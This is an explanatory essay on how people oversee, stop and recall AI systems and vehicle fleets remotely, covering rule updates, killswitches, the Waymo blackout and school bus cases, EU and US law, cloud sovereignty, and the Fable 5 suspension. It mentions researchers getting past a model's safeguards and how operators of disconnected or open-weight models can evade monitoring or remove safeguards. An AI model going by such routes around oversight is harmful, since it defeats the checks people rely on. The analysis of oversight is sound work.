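A device should check each new rule set before using it, even if the centre has already done so. CrowdStrike's central validator approved the faulty rule because it was also written for computers that would supply 21 values. The company has since corrected the validator and added a check on the computers. A vehicle could similarly reject a rule set that contains a blank boundary or more zones than its software can store. The centre should also test each rule set on the same software that the vehicles run.

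A vehicle that rejects its new rules still needs rules to follow. Cloudflare (2026) says it now prefers to "fail stale", which means using the last version that worked. If no such version is available, each service fails open or closed, depending on which does less harm.

Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That suits quota checks, since the worst result is that some customers use too much for a few hours. It would be much more dangerous for authorisation checks.

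To fail stale, a vehicle has to keep version 42 of its rules until version 43 has loaded and worked for a while. If the vehicle's software crashes several times while starting with version 43, the vehicle should return to version 42 by itself, because the centre may be unable to reach it. The code that makes this switch has to run before the rules load, because a crash during loading could otherwise prevent it from running.

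This is an exception to the protection against old rules described earlier. An attacker who can make version 43 fail could bring back permissions that the centre has withdrawn. The vehicle should therefore report the switch and still obey the expiry date on version 42. An accidental failure can be dangerous too, because if version 43 added the gas-leak ban, returning to version 42 removes it. Keeping urgent bans in a separate file would leave them in force when the ordinary rules fail.

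### Emergency stops

Emergency stops need a faster route than ordinary updates, but they can contain faults too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule. The killswitch reached every server within seconds. Nobody had used it on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

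Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, because engineers need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. The December failure is a better argument for restricting their use, because the testing tool did not affect customers and turning it off could have waited for a staged release. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

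A fleet's emergency channel could accept only a few short commands, such as "avoid this zone until 6 p.m." or "stop using the new route planner". Each vehicle would already have the code to carry them out, and staff would have tested that code with every type of rule. A short command leaves less room for error than a new rule set, but it still needs limits. According to one unofficial account of the Wuhan failure, Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop, so a fleet-wide command to halt in the road may be the most dangerous one a centre can send.

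Engineers must also be able to reach the controls. In both Cloudflare failures, the company's own security systems slowed engineers' access to repair tools. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

### Why errors coincide across a fleet

Even without a faulty update, vehicles that share a model and a rule set tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles has a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of road sign. On average, ten will misread it, and if their errors are independent, the number will rarely exceed 20. If every vehicle runs the same model on the same image of the sign, either none will misread it or all 1,000 will.

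Real fleets fall between these extremes. With n vehicles, an error probability p and a correlation ρ between any two vehicles' errors, the typical variation around the average is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With no correlation, this is about 3 vehicles. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. The average error rate stays at 1%, so an operator who tests vehicles one at a time would not notice the difference.

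Identical backups have the same problem. On 20 October 2026 a Google data centre in London lost its mains supply. A main and a standby controller should have started the generators (Google Cloud, 2026). Engineers had disconnected a second power line for repairs, but the sensors still detected voltage on its far side. Both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so both wrongly treated the line as available. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

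Different models can still fail together if they share a component. In February 2026, a faulty change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service for almost two hours, because they all depended on that filter.

### The cost of mixed versions

An operator could reduce this risk by running different software on different vehicles. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software during both of its failures, because it was replacing one with the other. In December only the older version crashed, which limited the damage. In November the oversized file harmed both versions in different ways.

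Suppose half the example fleet runs version A and half runs version B, and each version has an independent 1% chance of a disabling fault in any release. The chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half of it rises from 1% to almost 2%. The split is worthwhile if 500 working vehicles can keep essential deliveries going, but not if 500 stranded vehicles are enough to block the city.

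Mixed versions also need more testing. Three models and four rule sets make twelve combinations, and a rule that works with one model may fail with another. Some mixing is unavoidable, since every staged release creates it for a time and offline vehicles prolong it.

Accountability also becomes harder. A vehicle's log has to record both its model and its rule version. After a crash, investigators may find that a vehicle with the other version would have braked in time, and the operator would have to explain why it used the weaker one on that street.

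Staged releases raise a similar question about who takes the first risk. For one of its services, Cloudflare sends changes to customers on its free plan first. People who share a street with the first ten delivery vehicles to receive a change have not signed up for the service at all. An operator could rotate the test areas to spread the risk, but each first group should still include different vehicle types and road conditions, or it will miss faults that appear only in some of them.

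Operators can get much of the benefit by varying only the backup. The safety controller in a Simplex design already works differently from the AI, so the two are less likely to fail together. They also need separate sensors where possible, because a standby controller in London with different logic would have made the same mistake if it had relied only on the same voltage reading.

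## What human overseers can see and stop from a distance

Staged releases and separate backups limit the damage from a faulty rule, but someone still has to notice the fault and respond. For a fleet of vehicles, the people who do this usually work in a distant office. They see only what the vehicles send them, and their orders must arrive in time to help.

### Oversight before, during and after an action

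People can control a device's actions in advance by setting a general limit or by approving actions one at a time. The link has to work only once for the centre to deliver a limit, while individual approvals require a working link and a person free to answer each time. During an action, people can monitor the device and intervene. Afterwards, they can investigate using the device's logs, even if the link was down for hours, as long as the device kept them.

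| Kind of oversight | What it needs from the link | What happens without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | One delivery | The device keeps applying its old limit |
| Approval of a single action | Contact in both directions while the device waits | The device waits, skips the action or decides alone |
| Monitoring | A steady flow of telemetry | People see only the last known state |
| Intervention | Recent telemetry and a fast path for commands | The order doesn't arrive |
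| Investigation | An upload at any later time | It waits until the device reconnects |

Intervention is the most demanding part of remote oversight. Suppose an image from one of the example vehicles takes 250 ms to reach a remote employee, who needs two seconds to recognise a danger and press a button. If the command takes another 250 ms to return, the vehicle, moving at 10 metres a second, travels 25 metres before it starts to brake.

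Remote staff can't prevent most collisions, but they can respond after them. When a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, it braked by itself. A remote agent then called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Companies give their remote staff different powers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

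### What telemetry leaves out

A record of a vehicle's position, speed and current action might take 200 bytes. If all 1,000 example vehicles sent one every second, the fleet would need 1.6 megabits a second. Video from one camera per vehicle, at 2 megabits a second each, would need over a thousand times as much, and a small staff couldn't watch 1,000 screens. Operators therefore have to choose what to send and when.

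Sampling saves bandwidth but misses short events. Suppose each vehicle sends one record a minute, and one vehicle spends six seconds in a closed street. The chance that a record falls within those six seconds is 10%. Even after ten such violations, the chance that the centre has no record of any of them is about one in three. Sampling works much better for estimating something common, such as average speed.

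A vehicle can instead report unusual events, but only those its software recognises as unusual. A vehicle that mistakes a closed lane for an open one, as Waymo's did on Californian freeways, may record the drive as ordinary and send no report.

Delayed telemetry can mislead people trying to intervene. If the images are 30 seconds old, the vehicle may be 300 metres past the place they show. An employee might approve entry to a street that was empty in the image but no longer is. Each message should carry both its observation time and its arrival time, so that the software can refuse an approval based on an old image.

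Telemetry that a vehicle stores until it reconnects preserves evidence, but it arrives too late for anyone to intervene. Storage is also limited. Eight cameras recording at 2 megabits a second each produce 7.2 gigabytes an hour, so a 500-gigabyte drive fills in just under three days. When the vehicle then overwrites old records, it should keep the minutes around any known incident. Numbering the records in sequence lets an investigator see that some are missing, though not what they contained. The vehicle's clock also has to match the remote employee's, because an error of a few seconds could make the employee's answer appear to come after the action it caused.

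### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases they first request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. The company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its vehicles handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. Requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except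 where the power was still off.

The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the backlog of requests delayed answers and added to the congestion. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately would not identify which cars those were.

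City dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. One spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company review of city records, counts 31 calls from dispatchers to Waymo that took nearly three hours in total. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

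KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. The city could close a road, but it needed the company to stop the fleet.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the vehicles started having problems.

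### What the primary records confirm

Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It had 829 vehicles operating there during those hours, and some stopped more than once. KQED and SFCTA both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not vehicles.

Some of the stops did not happen at dark signals. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo wrote that the total may also include vehicles held up by traffic or other drivers. It added that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary. The logs are therefore good evidence of how long vehicles stood still but weaker evidence of why they stopped.

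In over 96% of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest, at most 63, by hand. This fits the 62 retrievals a Waymo spokesperson reported to KQED and the "at least 63" in SFCTA's account. First responders moved two vehicles themselves.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026 confirms the worldwide figure of about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, but it doesn't give the number working on the night of the blackout. Half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

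The letter also confirms the median one-way delays of 150 ms for US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. These exclude the time a request waits for an assistant and the time the assistant takes to answer. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds".

A San Francisco supervisor questioned the use of staff in the Philippines during an emergency, but moving them closer would have made little difference unless the mobile network was also failing, which Smith raises as a possibility. A signal's round trip at the median overseas delay takes half a second, and each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes.

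### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose each vehicle in the example fleet requests help once an hour, an answer takes two minutes of an employee's time, and 40 employees are on duty. The fleet sends 1,000 ÷ 60 = 16.7 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 40 ÷ 2 = 20. Utilisation, the share of the staff's time that requests take up, is therefore

16.7 ÷ 20 = 83%

This leaves some slack, but requests arrive irregularly, so a few still wait. The table's first two rows come from a standard queueing formula, assuming that requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer.

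| Requests a minute | Utilisation | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 | 83% | About one in five | 18 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | About two in three | 1 minute |
| 50 | More than the staff can handle | Nearly all | Rises towards 28 minutes |

If requests rise by only 14%, from 16.7 to 19 a minute, both the share that wait and the length of the wait more than triple. If a blackout triples the original rate to 50 a minute and overseers can handle only 20, the queue at first grows by 30 a minute. A dashboard that runs five minutes behind would not show the first 150 waiting vehicles.

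The growth then slows, because a waiting vehicle makes no further requests. The queue stops growing when about 600 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting or getting help, because the other 400, each making three requests an hour, send the 20 requests a minute that the staff can handle. After 55 minutes, the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension, more than 550 vehicles would already be waiting or getting help.

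The operator could call in more staff, but it would need 100 just to keep up and 120 to return to 83%. Alternatively, parking 600 vehicles in the first few minutes would reduce requests to what 40 employees can handle, which supports Koopman's argument for suspending the service early. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available vehicles if necessary.

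Smith, who has seen inadequate systems for handling excess requests elsewhere in the industry, suggests that they could cause longer delays than a staff shortage would alone. For example, if a vehicle sends a second request because nobody has answered its first, staff may deal with the same problem twice. If staff take requests strictly in order, a car blocking an ambulance can also be stuck behind dozens that are blocking nobody. Waymo told the city in March that it had introduced a form of triage.

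Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and told Markey that it is not material to judging how well the driving system performs, but no one can tell whether 70 people are enough in an emergency without it.

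### Letting vehicles decide more alone

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so vehicles there proceed through dark signals more decisively. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests.

There is a good case for this change. A four-way stop is a familiar rule, and a vehicle that waits in an intersection is itself a hazard. According to Waymo's letter, its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, so many of the checks probably add little. Vehicles that need less help also cope better if the mobile network fails. In the example, cutting requests by two-thirds would have the same effect on the queue as tripling the staff, and would work immediately.

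One argument against the change is that the 7,000 crossings don't show how well the vehicles would have handled the most doubtful intersections alone, because they could request help when they were unsure. Those intersections are the ones the change affects most. The change also applies to the whole fleet, so an error of judgement could recur at hundreds of intersections on the same evening. And if the blackout marker is wrong, a vehicle that expects dark signals might misinterpret a working one that it can't see clearly.

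For dark traffic signals, the change is probably an improvement, because waiting was dangerous and the right behaviour, treating the junction as a four-way stop, is well defined. But making fewer requests may not suit every emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now require proof that the vehicles can handle an earthquake. An earthquake may damage roads as well as knock out signals, and the four-way-stop rule would then help much less.

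Waymo has also begun to act earlier across its fleet. It reduced the number of vehicles before a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one vehicle blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. A forecast gave Waymo time to prepare, which it would not have before an earthquake.

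### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also make a vehicle less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for it.

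The vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay seems an unlikely explanation, because Novi is in the United States, where Waymo's median delay is 150 ms, and the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. The agent may have had a poor view, misread a good one, or been influenced by the cars that kept passing.

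Companies often say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office considers this case a reason to doubt that claim. A vehicle requests help when its software can't interpret a situation with confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. It can reject an instruction to drive into a cyclist it has detected, but it can't as easily reject a person's answer about whether a light is flashing.

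One solution is to let remote advice make a vehicle more cautious but not less, at least where waiting is safe. The Austin vehicle had already stopped. If an onboard rule had kept it there until its own cameras showed the stop arms had folded in, the wrong answer would have had no effect. The drawback is that a bus with a jammed stop arm could hold up the vehicle indefinitely, so a second employee would need the power to release it.

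At 1,000 requests an hour, the example fleet gets a wrong answer about once an hour even if staff answer only one in 1,000 wrongly. Mistakes may well become more common during a surge, when staff are in a hurry.

Waymo finished updating its software for school buses on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update. The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Better detection might lead to fewer questions about school buses, but it would not by itself stop a vehicle from acting on a wrong answer.

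### What the law requires

California's DMV testing regulations set training requirements for remote staff in section 227.38(f), which Zoox told Markey it meets. Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777, the state law behind the two-minute geofencing message, has also required companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The dispatcher in San Francisco waited more than 100 times as long. The limit applies only to calls from first responders, so a vehicle's own request can still wait in a queue.

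The California Public Utilities Commission also collects data on stops of two minutes or more. Waymo at first claimed its blackout figures were confidential. It released them three weeks later but reserved the right to keep its regular reports secret. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo's representatives still declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. Markey's office found no federal standard for how much delay is safe in remote assistance.

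The EU's AI Act takes a more general approach. Three of its articles set duties for high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. They must be able to detect anomalies, override an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
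- Article 26 applies to the organisations that use the systems. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Road vehicles mostly fall outside these articles because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules.

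A hospital server that stores its logs during a network failure can still satisfy Article 12. Article 14 is harder to satisfy from a distance, because a remote stop button has no effect on an offline device. The provider would probably need to install a stop control on site or make the device stop by itself after too long out of contact. The articles set no staff numbers or maximum waiting time, so an organisation would have to work out whether its overseers could cope with a surge.

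The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed platform and its communications fail or degrade, the directive bars it from selecting and engaging new targets by itself, but it may still attack targets an operator selected earlier.

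When the link is down, the weapon therefore can't select new targets but can still attack those an operator has already selected. An operator who learns that one of them is a civilian vehicle can't cancel the selection until the link returns. The directive partly addresses this by requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

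The rule on lost communications does not cover fully autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Most of these need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. People exercise much of their control before launch, through the weapon's design, its tests and the limits on where and for how long it may operate.

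## Who controls the centre: law, ownership and the power to switch off

Whoever controls the centre can use the remote stop button. A hospital that runs an AI model on its own server may still depend on a centre owned by a vendor in another country, and that vendor has to obey its own government. Governments and companies call freedom from such dependence "sovereignty", but they use the word to mean at least three different things.

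### Three meanings of sovereignty

Data location is the country where machines store and process the data. Legal reach is about which states can order someone to hand over the data or end the service. Operational control is the practical ability to change or disable the system, for example by sending an update or refusing to renew a licence. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* makes similar distinctions among the eight objectives it uses to assess cloud providers.

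Running a model locally can settle where the data are but leave the other two questions open. Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys a server from a US company to analyse its scans, and the scans never leave the building. The vendor keeps the key that signs updates, runs the policy server, and issues a licence that the hospital's server must renew monthly. The vendor could forbid some kinds of scan through the policy server, or end all analysis within a month by refusing to renew the licence. It could also send an update that uploads the scans, so even their location depends on the vendor unless the hospital checks each update first. Amazon made a change of this kind when it withdrew local processing from its Echo speakers.

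Encryption helps only if the hospital holds the keys. If the vendor holds the keys and a backup copy of the scans, a court order to the vendor may be enough to reveal the scans.

### Managed, disconnected and open-weight systems

The hospital could instead buy a system that works without connecting to the vendor, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware.

| | Device managed by its vendor | Disconnected system run by its customer | Open-weight model on the owner's hardware |
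|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | Owner, and the vendor if its software uploads them | Customer | Owner |
| Who can change the rules | Vendor; owner within the vendor's settings | Customer, within what the vendor's software allows | Owner |
| Who can patch faults | Vendor, remotely | Vendor writes the patch and customer installs it | Owner, with help from anyone the owner trusts |
| Who can stop the system | Vendor or owner | Customer | Owner |
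| What still needs contact | Licences, updates and policies | Purchase, licences and patches | Nothing after the download, except new versions |

In all three arrangements, a state with power over the building can also seize the machine or order the people there to switch it off.

Microsoft's Azure Local, which runs Azure cloud services on a customer's own servers, shows how a vendor can reduce its control in stages. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that in December 2025 the product still had to connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days. This requirement is similar to a 30-day lease that Microsoft can decline to renew.

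A newer version, called disconnected operations, removes the regular connection. Microsoft says customers can deploy and manage their software from a local control plane, without the public Azure cloud. Because the control plane runs on site, the customer needs more hardware but becomes the centre for day-to-day decisions.

Microsoft still decides who can get disconnected operations for Azure Local. According to Microsoft's instructions, a customer needs an active Azure subscription and approval, and must download the installation files through Azure's website. Gaynor (2026) adds in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* that customers must justify their business need and face hardware requirements, licensing restrictions and a limited choice of services.

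Security patches also have to come from outside, as msandbu points out in *Microsoft 365 Local and Azure Local Disconnected Released*. According to Vella's *Module 3*, a training course for the disconnected product, staff then have to install updates offline, solve problems locally and manually renew the certificates that the system's parts use to identify themselves to each other. If staff forget to renew a certificate, part of the system could stop working, just as it could if a hostile vendor switched it off.

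Google sells a comparable product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs without a connection to Google or the public internet. Its customers also depend on Google for new versions of the software.

A customer that loses its vendor can therefore keep working for a while, but its system becomes less secure. If the vendor normally fixes one serious fault a month, the customer will have six unpatched faults after half a year, and attackers can read about them. Isolating the system from outside networks reduces the danger, because an attacker first has to get into the building or get malicious code onto a memory stick that staff bring in.

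Open-weight models reduce central control the most. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop, according to the title of an article listed by Willison (2026). The model's developer can't switch off a copy like this, just as OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss, but nobody has to patch it for him either.

### What the CLOUD Act covers

The US CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In the government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a warrant could make a US provider disclose emails it had chosen to store abroad. Congress answered the question by passing the Act in March 2018, before the court ruled.

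Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021) reproduces the core rule, section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code. It requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose customers' communications and records in the providers' "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

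The section applies to data that a provider controls, so a US cloud company can't avoid it by building a data centre in Frankfurt. US officials still need a legal order, such as a warrant, because the section extends existing duties that already require one. The Act also lets providers challenge some orders that conflict with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States.

The same test makes disconnection a fairly strong protection. If the Lyon hospital runs its system alone and the vendor has neither a copy of the scans nor a way to fetch them, the vendor has nothing to disclose. The hospital could undo this protection during a support call by sending the vendor a diagnostic file that contains patient data.

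Section 2713 covers disclosure only. A government that wants to end a service needs a different power, such as export controls.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 a US export control order led the US company Anthropic to switch off two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. The company had released both three days earlier, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees.

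According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed that such a narrow finding justified recalling the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days.

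This is a documented case of a remote provider withdrawing a service, though temporarily and under orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the US use of export controls to restrict access to advanced models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who could switch quickly may have lost little. If the example fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles had sent its hard cases to Fable 5 and had no replacement, its share of wrong answers would have risen from 2.6% to 9.6% for almost three weeks.

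Fable 5 ran in data centres, where Anthropic could block every request, so this was not a case of a vendor disabling a model on a customer's own hardware. If customers had held the weights, the order could have stopped Anthropic from supporting them, but their copies would have kept running.

### EU measures on cloud sovereignty

The European Commission had proposed a law against this kind of dependence nine days before the order. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

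| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Equipment and customer data, including telemetry, stay in the EU unless the public body requires otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption | Staff are in the EU too, and controls block remote features that could disrupt the service |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country | Staff are EU citizens |
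| 4 | No | No foreign company or state controls the development of the software |

Level 1 deals mainly with data location. Level 2 adds protection against foreign legal orders and remote interference, and level 4 also covers who decides how the software develops. Providers could assess themselves for level 1, but the other levels would require an independent audit and a yearly review.

Governments would have a year from the law's entry into force to decide which level each sensitive activity needs. Any activity that had to move to another provider would have at most 12 months to do so. Public bodies could make an exception if no suitable service existed or if complying would be disproportionately expensive.

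US companies would probably struggle to meet level 2 and be unable to meet level 3. In *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, published on Mondaq, the law firm William Fry expects about a fifth of public-sector work to need level 2, for which a US provider may have to separate its European business from the rest. The firm considers level 3 closed in practice to a US company acting alone, because of the CLOUD Act. The Commission could recognise a country for level 3 only if, among other things, that country has no measures to compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service. The Fable 5 order makes this condition harder for the United States to meet, although it concerned models rather than cloud services.

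The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council could change the levels. The two decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Eurosmart (2026), an industry association, wants level 3 to exclude all foreign-controlled providers and wants to remove the exceptions that let data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects uncertainty in the meantime and says public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

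The Commission has already tried a similar scheme on its own purchases. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract to four providers of "sovereign cloud" services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. The Commission rated bidders from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full sovereignty). A provider's overall rating is its lowest on any of the eight objectives, so strong data protection can't compensate for a foreign owner.

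Bidders needed at least SEAL-2. The European Commission explains that a service at that level keeps running if a foreign supplier cuts off the underlying technology, but gets no more updates or security patches. The Commission also admits that SEAL-4 is currently unrealistic because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The proposed Act leaves hardware out of its criteria, so even a level 4 service could run on foreign processors.

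### What the developer can no longer see or recall

While access to Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Because the model runs on Anthropic's own servers, the company could give every user the new classifier at once when it restored access.

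Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) and monitor for attacks. All of this depends on requests passing through servers the developer can observe.

At a disconnected site, the developer sees no requests and can't tell whether anyone is misusing the model. It can supply a classifier with the product, but an improved version takes effect only once the customer installs it. Suppose the developer needs two weeks to build the new classifier and the site imports software once a month. Hosted users get the fix after two weeks, but the site may get it up to a month later. If the site's operator is the one misusing the model, it may never install the fix. If the model is open-weight, the operator can also remove the safeguards.

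Recall has the same problem. The level 2 criteria would make providers block any remote feature of foreign software that could seriously tamper with or disrupt a system, including during updates. This would protect a ministry from a foreign shutdown, but it could also prevent a developer from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. Software can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the device receives a genuine stop order from the vendor.

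Somebody on site can still oversee the model. A hospital in the EU keeps any human oversight duties the AI Act gives it, and it can run the developer's classifier, keep its own logs and report serious incidents. A recall would then work more like a safety notice for a medical device, which the hospital receives and acts on. This is reasonable for a hospital, but it depends on the operator wanting to prevent misuse. Attestation could show a visiting inspector that the classifier was loaded, but not that it had been running the month before.

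### Independence, privacy and safety

Governments that want independence can point to their reliance on a few foreign companies. The European Commission estimates that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It warns that a unilateral decision abroad could interrupt services in Europe, a risk that is hard to dismiss as hypothetical after the events of June 2026.

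Critics mostly object to the remedy. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* calls ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" tests in such an interconnected technology industry. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that institutions might end up with certified providers that can't support serious AI work. A hospital in that position would be accepting a worse model to avoid a small risk of losing a good one. This objection is stronger for tasks that need the best hosted models than for those a small local model already does well. An operator can also keep using a hosted model with a local one as a fallback.

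Customers need Microsoft's approval to run its disconnected product, which weakens vendors' claim that such products offer both their technology and local control. Vendors have a better argument about maintenance, because with a live connection they can repair thousands of systems within hours. But they could also use that connection to shut the systems down. Customers could test the vendor's patches on a separate machine before installing them, which would slow repairs somewhat but let them refuse a patch.

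Local execution helps protect privacy because a provider can't leak or hand over data it never received. Safety monitoring weakens this protection, as Anthropic's 30-day retention policy shows, and the company acknowledges that the policy hurts it with customers. But keeping data local doesn't protect people from whoever runs the server. If a hospital employee looks through patients' questions to a disconnected model, no outside company will notice.

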